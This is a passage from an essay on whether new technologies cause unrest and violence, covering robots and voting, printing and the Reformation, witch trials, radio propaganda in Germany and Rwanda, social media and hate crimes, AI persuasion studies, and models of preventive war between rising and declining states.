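None of this insurance covered the loss of a job to a machine. Britain introduced compulsory unemployment insurance in 1911, but only for certain trades. It's also hard to measure how much unrest such schemes prevented, because governments often introduced them where they already expected trouble.

Jobs and unions therefore explain the shift from riots to strikes better than the vote does. They reinforced each other, because a union has more power when employers need its members. The vote probably mattered more later, once workers had it and could use it when their unions were weak.

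### Robots and votes

Industrial robots have replaced many factory workers since the 1990s, often in places where unions were already declining. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 American presidential election in areas where firms had installed more robots, even after they adjusted for competition from imports and the movement of jobs abroad. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if the use of robots hadn't grown in the years just before the vote.

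Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided the result. The link between robots and votes matters more than the claim about who would have won, and it also appears outside the United States. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* that people in western Europe whose likely jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

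These studies can't show whether the same people would have rioted without the vote. The switchboard operators who were replaced could vote too, since American women had won that right nationwide in 1920, but it did not save their jobs.

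## Did printing, radio and social media cause wars and massacres?

Knitters and farm labourers fought over machines that threatened their pay. Many people blame the printing press for far bloodier conflicts. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, Martin Luther attacked the practices of the Catholic Church in 1517, and by 1648 Catholics and Protestants had fought long wars in Germany, France and the Netherlands. If the press did lead to these wars, good jobs and strong unions offer little protection, because the danger comes from the ideas a technology spreads.

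The claim is that the press spread the Reformation, the Reformation split Europe into hostile political camps, and the split led to war. Economists have tested the first step with some care, but the argument for the other two relies mostly on the order in which events happened.

### The press and the Reformation

Luther was not the first to object to the wealth and power of the clergy. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) describes earlier movements that did, including the Waldensians, the Lollards and the Hussites. The Church and its allies suppressed them, and had the Czech preacher Jan Hus burned at the stake in 1415. People had wanted reform for centuries, so that desire alone can't explain why Luther got further.

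Printing is an obvious candidate for a technology that caused wars and massacres. Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, so a preacher could hide it easily and read it aloud to people who couldn't read.

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2011) compares cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that didn't. Printers went where they had customers, and the Church was one of the biggest, so many presses were in bishops' cities, which were slower to become Protestant. Because this would bias a simple comparison, the paper uses a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's associates kept the method of casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby cities were more likely to get a press whatever their religious leanings. The paper also adjusts for other factors,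 such as population, universities and the distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where the leading reformers worked.

The table shows how much more likely a city with an early press was to be Protestant, in percentage points.

| Year | Plain comparison, with adjustments | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear difference | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

Rubin thinks the plain comparison understates printing's effect because it can't fully remove the Church's influence. That's plausible, but the larger figures depend on the statistical method. A different method gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was negative, though not clearly different from zero. The published article, *Printing and Protestants* (2014), puts the effect in 1600 at 29 points "at minimum", which seems too strong. The evidence is better for an early effect of printing than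 for a lasting one. Rubin says that politics, the spread of presses and the Catholic revival mattered more later in the century.

Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition between printers. A printer with rivals had to cut prices or find something different to sell. In a summary for LSE, they report that one additional printing firm lowered a city's book prices by 25%, and that Protestant ideas spread most where several printers were already competing when Luther appeared.

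*New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a draft covering 191 German-speaking cities, used the deaths of printers as a natural experiment, because a death could break up a local cartel and let new firms in. It found that each extra firm before the Reformation raised a city's chance of later producing at least 50 Protestant publications by 18 percentage points. For Catholic publications, the effect was only 5 points and could easily be due to chance. But at a threshold of 25 publications, the effect was larger for Catholic publications (24 points) than for Protestant ones (14 points). Competition seems to have produced more religious argument on both sides, and which side's output rose more depends on the threshold used.

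Cities with more competition and more Protestant printing were also more likely to pass laws adopting the Reformation. An earlier version, *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015), found that competition mattered most where city governments were least independent of feudal lords. These laws are the best-documented political result of the press, and they often set up public schools and poor relief.

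All this evidence is strongest for Germany. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall question whether the German pattern holds elsewhere, because reformers dominated the German press to an unusual degree in Luther's early years.

### From a divided Church to war

Europeans fought religious wars before they had printing presses. After Hus's execution, his followers fought off several crusades between 1419 and 1434. Printing also spread in places that had no religious war. Venice was one of the largest printing centres in Europe, yet Italy remained Catholic and had no war between Catholics and Protestants.

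Print was probably most closely connected to fighting in the German Peasants' War of 1524–26. The rebels printed their demands, known as the Twelve Articles, and perhaps 25,000 copies circulated within a few months. Scattered groups of peasants could therefore make the same demands at the same time. The lords crushed the revolt and killed as many as 100,000 people. Print probably helped the revolt spread, but German peasants had rebelled several times in the decades before Luther, and many of their complaints were about serfdom, rents and access to forests.

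Rulers did much to turn a religious dispute into a political one. City councils and princes could take over Church property and free themselves from bishops by becoming Protestant, and Henry VIII of England broke with the pope largely because he wanted to end his marriage. Rubin reports that the Habsburgs, who stayed Catholic, burned nearly 2,000 Protestants in the Low Countries between 1523 and 1555. Printed books helped spread Protestant beliefs, but these killings also depended on rulers' decisions.

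Religious division didn't always lead to war, either. Rubin cites Murat Iyigun's argument that the Ottoman threat led the pope and the emperor, Charles V, to make concessions to the Protestants. Charles went to war with the Protestant princes in 1546, soon after arranging a truce with the Ottomans. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed each prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, then went more than sixty years without a general religious war, while its printers produced more books than ever.

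The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, about 170 years after Gutenberg invented his printing press. Protestant nobles in Bohemia threw two of their Catholic king's governors out of a castle window in Prague because they believed he was taking away their religious and political rights. But the sides didn't divide strictly by religion. Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor, then joined the war against him in 1635. Lutheran Saxony was neutral or allied with the emperor at the start and end of the war, but fought against him in between. The historian Peter Wilson argues in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) that the war was mainly a struggle over the empire's political and religious order rather than a war of religion. About five million people died, most from disease and hunger.

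The argument that printing caused war is weakest at the step from religious division to war. The press probably helped create a Europe with two rival churches. Whether their followers fought depended on foreign threats, dynasties, and whether rulers could agree on a settlement and keep it. These conditions changed from decade to decade while printing steadily expanded, so printing can't explain why war came in 1618 and not in 1580.

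### Printed manuals and witch trials

The case against the press is more direct for the witch trials, which killed around 45,000 people in Europe between 1450 and 1750. In 1485 a bishop at Innsbruck stopped a series of trials that the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer had begun. Kramer then wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a manual that explained what witches did and how to question, convict and execute them. Printers published it repeatedly from the late 1480s onwards.

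*Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) compared the publication of witch-hunting manuals with the timing of trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. Cities were more likely to begin holding trials after new editions appeared nearby and after neighbouring cities held trials. The manuals gave magistrates a theory of witchcraft and a procedure to follow, and the neighbouring trials showed them how to apply both.

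This is better evidence than the link between printing and the Thirty Years' War, because the books told officials to prosecute witches and prosecutions followed. But the evidence is observational, and printers may have issued new editions because people were already worried about witches. The worst of the trials also came between about 1560 and 1630, several decades after the manual's first success.

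Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2018) offer a rival explanation in *Witch Trials*. Using records of more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries, they found that trials were most intense where Catholics and Protestants competed for followers. In their view, each church prosecuted witches to advertise its power to protect people from evil. Both explanations could be right, in which case the press contributed in two ways, by spreading the manuals and by helping to create the competition. Printing also helped critics of the trials. The physician Johann Weyer published an attack on them in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published another in 1631.

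### Radio and the Nazis

Researchers can test the effects of radio much better, because distance and hills determine who can hear a station. In Germany, they can also compare radio's effects before and after control of the stations changed.

Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared their estimates of radio signal strength across Germany with election results. The government controlled radio before 1933. From 1929 its political broadcasts supported the democratic Weimar Republic, and the Nazis had almost no access to the airwaves. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, but it grew more slowly in areas where more people could listen to the radio.

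Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, took over the radio, and held an election five weeks later. In that election the effect of radio reversed, and the Nazis did better where the signal was stronger. Radio then helped them recruit party members and later encouraged ordinary Germans to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities.

The later propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. In places with little such history, it reduced anti-Semitic acts.

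The Nazis became the largest party in parliament in July 1932, while their opponents still controlled radio broadcasts, so radio didn't bring them to power. After they took control of the state, radio helped them consolidate their rule and persecute Jews.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station with close ties to the extremists, called Tutsi "cockroaches", urged listeners to kill them, and sometimes named people and places to attack.

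In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals, as a natural experiment. He compared each village's reception with the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the 1994 genocide. He estimates that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of all perpetrators.

RTLM also affected people who couldn't hear it. Militia violence rose in villages near those with good reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Militias recruit and travel, so a militia that a broadcast helped form in one village could endanger neighboring villages.

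Others doubt that radio mattered so much. Scott Straus (2007), in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, drew on interviews with around 200 convicted perpetrators. Most said that officials, neighbours or armed groups had recruited them in person, and few gave the radio as their reason. He concluded that RTLM had a real but limited effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners and signalling that the authorities approved of the killing. Gordon Danning (2018) argued in the journal *Civil Wars* that researchers can't assume a station influenced people wherever they could receive it, and need to check maps of reception against what is known about events on the ground.

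The prosecution records are also imperfect, because community courts relied on witnesses and may have missed killers in villages where few Tutsi survived. Straus's and Yanagizawa-Drott's findings are more compatible than they seem. A man recruited by a neighbour might never have mentioned the radio, even if the neighbour had acted on what he heard on it. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about nine tenths of the perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM. The army, the militias and local officials were the main instruments of the genocide.

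### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Germany took in about a million asylum seekers in 2015, and attacks on refugees and their homes rose sharply. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied 3,335 of these attacks, from arson to assault. They measured hostility to refugees by counting hostile posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party. In weeks with a larger number of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily than in otherwise similar towns where people used it less.

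To test whether news about refugees had caused both the posts and the attacks, Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet stopped working. During these outages, the link between hostile posts and attacks in heavy-use towns largely disappeared, although the news was the same. This makes it much more likely that Facebook contributed to the attacks.

The study's weakest point is how it measures Facebook use. Facebook doesn't publish figures for each town, so one of the study's measures was the number of local people who followed the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. The page was popular and had nothing to do with politics, but the number of followers is an imprecise guide to who saw posts about refugees. Another limitation is that the study is about hate crimes, which are serious but far smaller in scale than a massacre or a war.

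In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and colleagues found that wider use of the social network VK in Russia led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong. The effect of the Nazi broadcasts had also depended on their audience's existing views.

The best-known accusation against Facebook concerns Myanmar, where soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya Muslims in 2017 and drove around 700,000 into Bangladesh. Officers had used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and Facebook admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using it to incite violence. But this doesn't show how many Rohingya would have survived without Facebook, since the army already had the weapons and the orders.

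### Why the same medium can do opposite things

New media make persuasion cheaper. After Gutenberg, book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century, or about 90% in total. But all sides can use new media to persuade unless someone prevents it, and this persuasion tends to sway people who already partly agree.

Mass media also help people coordinate. Someone who hears a call to violence on the radio knows his neighbours have heard it too. He may join in because he expects others to, or because he fears what they will do if he refuses, even if the broadcast hasn't changed his opinion of the victims. This would help explain the spread of militias in Rwanda and fits Straus's account of people whose neighbours recruited them.

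A third factor is who controls the medium. German radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote under one government and increased it under the next, using the same transmitters. Printing was harder to control because a banned author could find a printer in another city. This protected dissenters, but it also made harmful books, such as a manual for torturing witches, hard to suppress.

Radio has reduced violence elsewhere. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes studied broadcasts that urged fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to surrender. In areas that received more of these messages, more fighters defected and fewer people died.

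*Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (Elizabeth Levy Paluck, 2009) describes an experiment in Rwanda in which groups of people listened for a year to either a radio drama about reconciliation or one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought their community expected of them, and how they behaved, but had little effect on their personal beliefs. This suggests that radio can influence people's behaviour even when it doesn't persuade them.

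Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to stop using Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. The people who left Facebook had slightly worse attitudes to other ethnic groups afterwards than those who stayed, mainly in areas where they had few neighbours from those groups. Asimovic and colleagues had expected leaving Facebook to improve these attitudes.

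### Persuasion by AI

Earlier media carried the same message to everyone, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections at any hour and for almost no money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more important because giving up money is harder than changing a survey answer.

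An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger or tailoring its arguments to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

AI can also argue people out of extreme views. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

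None of these experiments measured violence, and persuasion is a poor proxy for it. Researchers pay participants to concentrate, while outside the laboratory most people ignore most political messages. Donating a few pounds is also much easier than attacking a neighbour. And because a conversation with a chatbot is private, someone it convinces doesn't learn from it that others are ready to act, knowledge that was much of what made radio dangerous in Rwanda.

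Experiments might also make AI look safer than it is, because they measure average effects and a terrorist attack needs only one person. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users made one in a million of them willing to kill. That would produce 100 potential killers, but an experiment with 10,000 participants would have only about a 1% chance of including even one. Such experiments can show that AI is good at changing minds, but they can neither confirm nor rule out a rare effect on violence.

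The philosopher Petr Jedlička is more interested in how people react to AI than in what it persuades them to do. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises forecasts in which people slowly lose control to AI without much resistance. He thinks organised resistance is more likely, and imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. Such an upheaval could happen before anyone builds that AI.

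Printing is one of his examples, along with the Luddites and the Swing riots. He sees it as a catalyst that made the mass spread of Reformation ideas possible, and calls it "plausibly implicated" in the Thirty Years' War. He uses these cases as aids to thought and says that AI need not repeat them. But people did resist in most of his examples, and a list that also included the telephone operators, or the decades of peace after Augsburg, would make organised conflict look less likely. The Reformation is also an odd model for resistance to AI, because Luther's followers were fighting the Church and loved the press, which Luther called God's highest gift.

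His argument that expectations alone can cause conflict is more convincing. The Bohemian nobles revolted because they feared what their king would do next, and people who believe that AI will soon take their jobs or kill them can organise without waiting for proof.

Who controls AI systems may matter more than how persuasive the systems are. A handful of companies run the most widely used ones, so these systems are more like a national radio network than the hundreds of printers in sixteenth-century Germany. A government that took them over could, within days, change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get, much as Hitler changed what Germans heard on the radio in the five weeks before the election of March 1933. Models that anyone can download make such a takeover harder, but like the printing press, they also make it harder to stop people from spreading instructions for violence.

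## Do technological shifts in power between states lead to war?

Technology can change which of two states would win a war, as railways and steel did in the nineteenth century. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead may start a war while it still has a chance of winning, to stop the rival from becoming stronger. Political scientists call this a preventive war.

It isn't obvious why a shift in power should lead to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would win could both do better by dividing what they are disputing roughly as a war would. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to do so.

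Shifts in power can lead to war partly because governments keep military secrets and have reasons to lie about them. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and thought Japan wouldn't dare to fight. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders knew far more than the Russians about how a decade of reform and training had improved the Japanese army, but they couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. New military technology makes such mistakes more likely, because nobody has yet seen it used in a war.

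The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither government has any secrets.

### Fighting before the odds get worse

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. One state is rising, and its chance of winning a war will grow from p1 today to p2 tomorrow. A war today settles who gets both prizes, and each side loses c by fighting. Both states care slightly less about tomorrow than today, so they multiply tomorrow's gains by d, a number just below 1.

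1. If the declining state attacks today, it wins with probability 1 − p1, so it can expect (1 − p1)(1 + d) − c.
2. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1.
3. Tomorrow the rising state will offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(1 − p2 − c).
4. The declining state does better by attacking today if d(p2 − p1) is greater than p1 + c(1 − d).

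The table works this out for c = 0.1 and d = 0.9.

| Rising state's chance of winning today | Its chance tomorrow | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.42 | 1.45 | peace |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.18 | war |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.00 | peace |

When the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 0.2 to 0.7, both sides lose by fighting. Both would do better if the rising state gave up all of today's prize and 0.56 of tomorrow's. But tomorrow it will need to give up only 0.2, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise of more. The declining state expects this, so it attacks. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism drives Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the rich extend the vote to prevent a revolt because the poor wouldn't believe a promise of future payments.

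Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven a much harder bargain with the Americans if it had controlled much of the world's oil.

In this model, making war somewhat more costly does little to keep the peace. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the right-hand side of the condition only from 0.21 to 0.23. A higher cost makes attacking today less attractive to the declining state, but it also weakens that state's position tomorrow, because the rising state can then offer it less. Only a very high cost changes the result. If the rising state's chance today is 0.2 and c is above 0.52, the declining state gets less from attacking than the 1 it could get by accepting today's prize.

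### How large a shift, and how fast?

The answer depends heavily on assumptions about the cost of war. Fearon's own model has an endless series of prizes instead of two, and a war costs a fixed amount, once. With the numbers above, even a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 then leads to war, because attacking is worth 7.9 and waiting is worth at most 6.31. A single concession today can't make up for a smaller share of every later prize, and a one-off cost of 0.1 is tiny compared with the value of an endless series of prizes.

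Powell assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of everything the two sides are fighting over, which seems more realistic because a ruined province stays poor for a long time. If that fraction is a fifth and both states are patient, war follows only when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points from one round of bargaining to the next. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. A rival that gains 50 points over 50 years can avert war by making concessions along the way, but it may be unable to if it gains them in a single year.

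The model also assumes that war settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the model doesn't explain how. Germany lost the First World War, gave up territory and colonies, and had to limit its army to 100,000 men, but twenty years later it was strong enough to start another war.

### Sixteen rivalries

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from a Harvard project led by the political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known count of how often shifts in power lead to war. It lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. It is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison has used the sixteen cases to argue that war between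 the United States and China is more likely than not.

Hanania (2021) argues in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* that Allison's figure of 12 wars in 16 cases is useless for prediction. Allison doesn't define how fast a state must rise or what counts as "ruling", so it is unclear why he included some cases and not others. Allison's project listed another 14 candidates, seven of which ended in war. Including them lowers the share of cases that ended in war from 75% to 63% (19 of 30). Among the cases since 1950, only one in seven led to war.

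The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* argues that the project can't have picked a biased sample because it tried to include every case since 1500. It also admits that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. Hanania answers that the bias lies in the definition, which excludes states that grow rich without challenging anyone, as Japan did after 1945. He compares this to finding the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how often they fight, and using the result to predict fights between any two strong men.

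That is a serious objection, and the file has two further problems as evidence about technology. First, some of its rising powers owed little to new technology. Charles V, whose Habsburg family overtook France in the 1520s, inherited most of his lands and was elected Holy Roman emperor. Second, the rising power often attacked first, as Sweden did in 1630 and Japan in 1904, whereas in a preventive war the declining power should attack first.

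An older school, power transition theory, does expect the challenger to attack. A.F.K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a rising state becomes as powerful as the leading one and is dissatisfied with the international order. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), even a defender of the theory accepts that researchers haven't settled how to measure dissatisfaction. Without such a measure, they may be tempted to infer a state's dissatisfaction from the war it is supposed to explain. The roundtable discusses a book by Steve Chan, who worries that talk of a "Thucydides trap" could make war more likely by persuading leaders that a clash is coming.

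Power shifts are also far from the only cause of war. A standard list has 95 wars between states since 1816, and the Belfer Center counts only six of them as part of a struggle between a rising and a ruling power. But those six include both world wars, so they account for a very large share of the deaths.

### Germany's fear of Russian railways

Germany in 1914 fits the model of preventive war better than most cases. German war planners assumed that Russia would need six weeks to mobilise, which would give their army time to defeat France first. French loans then paid for new Russian railways that cut the mobilisation time to two weeks. Russia was also enlarging its army, which observers expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917. Several German leaders wanted to fight before that happened.

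A bargain would have been hard to make. Fearon argues that a promise by Russia not to push its interests in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy.

He doesn't think this logic alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to gamble. The historian A.J.P. Taylor went further, writing that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Taylor's claim only partly fits France's attack on Prussia in 1870. France wanted to stop Prussia's rise, but the Prussian chancellor, Bismarck, also wanted the war and provoked it.

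Industrial growth was slow, but a government could quickly turn its results into military strength. Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, about a fifth of a percentage point a year, which gave Britain plenty of time to adjust. By contrast, Russia's railways and army programme threatened to make Germany's war plan unworkable within a few years.

### Why Britain didn't fight the United States

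The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s, and by 1914 the United States used three times as much energy as Britain and made three times as much iron and steel. Its navy nearly tripled in tonnage between 1900 and 1910. In late 1895 a dispute over the border of Venezuela raised fears of an Anglo-American war and caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. A few weeks later, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his finance minister that such a war had become "something more than a possibility".

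Britain instead conceded to the Americans over boundaries in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal, and got little in return. The Admiralty had a rule that the Royal Navy must match the next two largest fleets combined, but it quietly left the American fleet out of the count. In 1904 its senior admiral thought planning for a war with America was a waste of time, because Britain would certainly lose.

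This resembles the last row of the table, where the rising state is already so strong that attacking it is pointless. Salisbury thought Britain could have reduced American power by intervening in the American Civil War, but had missed its chance, and "two such chances are not given to a nation". But few people in London in the 1860s could have known how much American industry would grow. To fight a preventive war, leaders must recognise a shift before it has happened, and a slow economic shift is easy to miss until it is too late to stop.

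Britain also had more dangerous rivals closer to home, especially Germany, and no ally in the Americas. A shared language and similar political systems, which people often credit for the peace, probably made American supremacy easier to accept, but the two countries had much the same language and institutions when they went to war in 1812.

Spain and Portugal avoided war in a different way. New ocean-going ships had made Portugal the leading trading power of the fifteenth century, and Columbus's voyage of 1492 suddenly made Spain a rival. The pope drew a line dividing the new lands, and the two kingdoms moved it westwards in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. Both were short of money and remembered a recent war between them that had ended in stalemate. Both crowns also feared excommunication, so the pope could partly act as the court and police force that states otherwise lack, whereas no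 one has comparable authority over the great powers today.

### Weapons that favour attack

Technology can also affect the risk of war by changing the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to attack or to defend. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that war is more likely when attacking is easier and when a state can't tell whether its neighbour's weapons are for attack or defence. In those conditions, a state that arms itself for protection looks like a threat. When defending is easier and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, as forts do from siege guns, states can protect themselves without alarming their neighbours.

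Fearon sets out when the advantage of striking first can cause war. In his example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Between states, peace breaks down if striking first raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell shows that this is the same problem as a rival's rise, because a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side the chance to strike first.

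Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in this advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He also points out that some "offensive" weapons may discourage war. If a technology makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, a government that cares mainly about survival has more reason to avoid fighting.

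Gunpowder gave attackers an advantage that didn't last. Ottoman cannon helped break the walls of Constantinople in 1453, and in the 1490s French siege guns quickly took Italian fortresses built to resist for months. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls that absorbed cannon fire and angled bastions that let defenders shoot along every approach. By the mid-sixteenth century sieges were slow again. Guns and the new forts were expensive, which helped rulers who could tax large territories. This may be one reason European wars became rarer and larger between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries.

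In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber tested the theory on more recent technologies: railways, the artillery and rifles of the late nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that what happened in battle often did not fit the common rule of thumb that greater mobility helps the attacker and greater firepower helps the defender. Prussia used railways to gather its armies quickly, for example, but defenders could use their own lines and wreck the track as they retreated.

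Lieber also found that leaders rarely went to war because they thought technology had made attacking easy. Many German commanders expected the war of 1914 to be long and bloody. Hitler wanted to conquer land in the east well before his generals had worked out how to use tanks. Nuclear weapons made it almost impossible for one superpower to conquer the other, but the superpowers still competed for military advantage. In Lieber's view, political aims mattered much more than the balance between attack and defence.

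Lieber examined only four technologies, and leaders' private beliefs are hard to establish. But his conclusion fits the outbreak of war in 1914 well. Railways made that war more likely because they were about to make Russia stronger, whether or not they made attacking easier.

### Conquest across a wide gap

Power transition theories concern states that are nearly equal in power. But much of the violence of the industrial age occurred when one side was so far ahead that it could easily conquer the other.

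Daniel Headrick described how this happened in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and over 84% by 1914. They had long wanted land and trade in Africa and Asia, but disease, distance and local armies had often kept them near the coasts. Steamboats let them carry guns up rivers, as the British did in China in 1841. Quinine protected them against malaria, which had killed a large share of the Europeans who went to West Africa. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns then let small forces defeat much larger ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed around 10,000 people and lost about fifty.

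Headrick argued that technology made conquest so easy that minor motives were enough, and that officers or traders on the spot could start a war their government hadn't planned. He didn't claim that technology supplied the motive. The result could be different when the weaker side could get modern weapons. Ethiopia had bought large numbers of rifles before Italy invaded, and its army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896.

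In the bargaining model, a hopelessly weak state should give in without a fight, and many rulers did sign away their territory under threat. Others fought because the invaders wanted everything, or because they had never faced a machine gun and didn't know how bad their chances were. Surrender didn't bring safety. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned from 1885 to 1908, soldiers killed and mutilated people to force them to collect rubber. The population probably fell by millions, though there was no census. Many of the deaths came from disease and hunger.

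Colonial conquest is therefore the clearest example of new technology leading to large-scale killing between societies. It is easy to overlook because compilers of lists of wars between states don't count most of the victims' societies as states.

### How inventions become national power

Whether AI could shift power fast enough to cause a preventive war depends partly on how a technology makes a country stronger. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, and that the country that gains most is the one that spreads them through its whole economy, which takes decades. He disputes the usual account, in which a country pulls ahead by inventing things first and dominating the new industries.

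Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany had the best scientists and led the world in synthetic dyes and other new chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it was better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to the next. Ding credits this largely to the many ordinary mechanical engineers that American colleges and technical institutes trained. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding argues that it didn't because the United States had far more people who could put computers to use in other industries.

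Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge home market and plenty of coal and land. But the dynamo's slow effect on factories supports Ding's view that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and fast enough to provoke a preventive war are extremely rare.

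If AI spreads in the same way, the country that builds the best model first will gain little from it for some years. Its rivals will have time to catch up or make a deal, so a preventive attack would make little sense. The argument is weaker for military uses, because an army can use a program that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks without millions of trained engineers in the wider economy. Similarly, Russia's railways changed the German generals' calculations while most Russians were still farming by hand.

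### Would a state attack to win the AI race?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, asked whether a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They concluded from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state with AGI was more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI was to attack to prevent a monopoly.

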